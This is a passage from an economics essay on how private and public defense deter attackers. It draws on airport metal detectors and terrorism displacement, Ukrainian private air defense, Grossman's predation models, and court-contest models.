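Everything so far assumes that attackers will stop when attacking is no longer profitable. Organized attackers may have goals other than profit, and they have more money and patience than a burglar. Terrorism is a useful test because governments have protected some targets almost completely.

In January 1973 American airports began screening every passenger with metal detectors, and other countries soon did the same. In a study published in 1993, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler statistically analyzed several kinds of transnational terrorist attack together, using data from 1968 to 1988. They found that hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them also fell, but assassinations of officials outside them rose.

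Some of the fall in hijackings was also due to a February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Havana. And it's hard to know which kidnappings would have been hijackings if people could still have carried guns onto planes. But the pattern fits what a determined group would do, and it appeared even though nearly all flights were protected. Universal home defense might similarly stop organized criminals from breaking into homes but leave them free to rob or kidnap people on the street.

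Metal detectors were still worth having, because hijackings endangered hundreds of people at once and a group that has to switch to a method it likes less will often achieve less. But it would be a mistake to measure the detectors' success by hijackings alone.

In 2025 and 2026, some Ukrainian enterprises worked with the military to set up their own air defenses against Russian drones. This is the closest real example of the idea that owners can protect their own property from a powerful attacker. A power company has good reason to pay for such defenses, since the armed forces can't be everywhere and the company knows which of its transformers matter most.

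The war in Ukraine is also a clear case in which defense has not brought peace. A factory that shoots down a drone saves itself, but the next drone can go to another factory, much as a burglar goes next door. And Russia isn't attacking power stations to steal equipment, so making the attacks lose money won't stop them. Chowdhury and Topolyan cite a projection that six years of war will cost Russia $1.69 trillion and Ukraine $386 billion. A government willing to lose over four times as many dollars as its victim is not behaving like the thief who stays home when he expects to make less than $100.

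Private air defense can still reduce the damage, and it may help end the war sooner by making attacks achieve less. Both are good reasons to have it, but neither means that widespread defense makes attackers lose interest.

Peace between states can also break down. Grossman lists the depreciation and obsolescence of fortifications among the factors that determine whether a territorial dispute can end peacefully. Grossman also warns that a peaceful settlement may collapse after a military innovation that the other side can't verify. A state that suspects its rival has a secret way through its border defenses can no longer rely on them. The equivalent for homes is a flaw that only burglars know about, and how long peace lasts then depends on how fast manufacturers fix it.

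### Police and courts

Grossman argues that people can have secure property without a state, and that even with an advanced legal system, the most important thing a person does to protect property is probably "locking one's doors." But in the same model, police and courts can also help in two ways.

First, they can add to the household's own defense. If public protection is worth *r*, an attack stops being profitable when *H + r* reaches *θK*. For the household with $20,000 and a *θ* of 0.5, public protection worth $8,000 would reduce what it has to spend from $10,000 to $2,000.

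Second, they can impose a fixed cost on every attack, however little the attacker spends on it. If a burglar has a 5% chance of an arrest that would cost him $3,000, that fixed cost is $150. Adding it to the model lowers what the household must spend to deter him from $10,000 to about $8,300. If good camera footage and a competent police force raised the chance of arrest to 50%, the fixed cost would be $1,500 and deterrence would cost about $5,300. Grossman doubts that fixed costs are high enough in most places to explain why so much property is safe. They matter here because private and public protection work together to raise them. A recording helps detectives, but it is worth little if nobody looks for the burglar.

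Private defense can also replace public protection. Grossman mentions Juan Mendoza's work on when a state will rely on its citizens' own efforts to protect property instead of paying for protection itself. A city whose richer neighborhoods all had drones and guards might cut its police budget, and voters there might not object. People without drones would then be less protected than before.

Courts don't eliminate the cost of conflict either. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) treat a lawsuit as another contest, in which each side spends money on lawyers instead of guns. They argue that enforcing property rights is expensive even in rich countries with good institutions. In their model, an accurate court gives an advantage to the side telling the truth, but spending also affects who wins. Suppose the rightful owner wins 90% of the time when both sides spend equally.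 In the simplest version of the model, an opponent who spends nine times as much reduces that to 50%. Poor victims may therefore get little from a court that is fair in every other way.

The two sides differ most about who should be in charge. Buterin and Foresight Institute fear a protector with too much power. Grossman, in *Make us a king*, finds that if predation is effective enough, everyone is better off under a king who can make people contribute to a common defense, even if he rules for the benefit of an elite. This includes would-be predators, because there is more to share when fewer people live by taking. *Producers and Predators* (1998) likewise finds that the losses from predation depend heavily on whether people make decisions about guarding collectively or individually.

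These positions are closer than they look, because Grossman thinks a king is worth having when attack is effective, and Buterin expects one to appear under the same condition. If defense became very strong, people would need a powerful protector less and could more safely limit its power. But somebody would still have to arrest a burglar caught on camera and decide what to do about a householder whose drone attacked the wrong person.

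Skaperdas and Vaidya say that modern states restrain conflict partly through laws and divided powers that also bind the government. This kind of mutual suspicion already exists, since courts can overrule the police, voters can remove the officials who direct them, and a homeowner's footage can show that an officer lied. Home cameras add to these checks only if their owners control the recordings. If the police could watch every camera without asking, the cameras would make the police stronger and leave households less protected from them.
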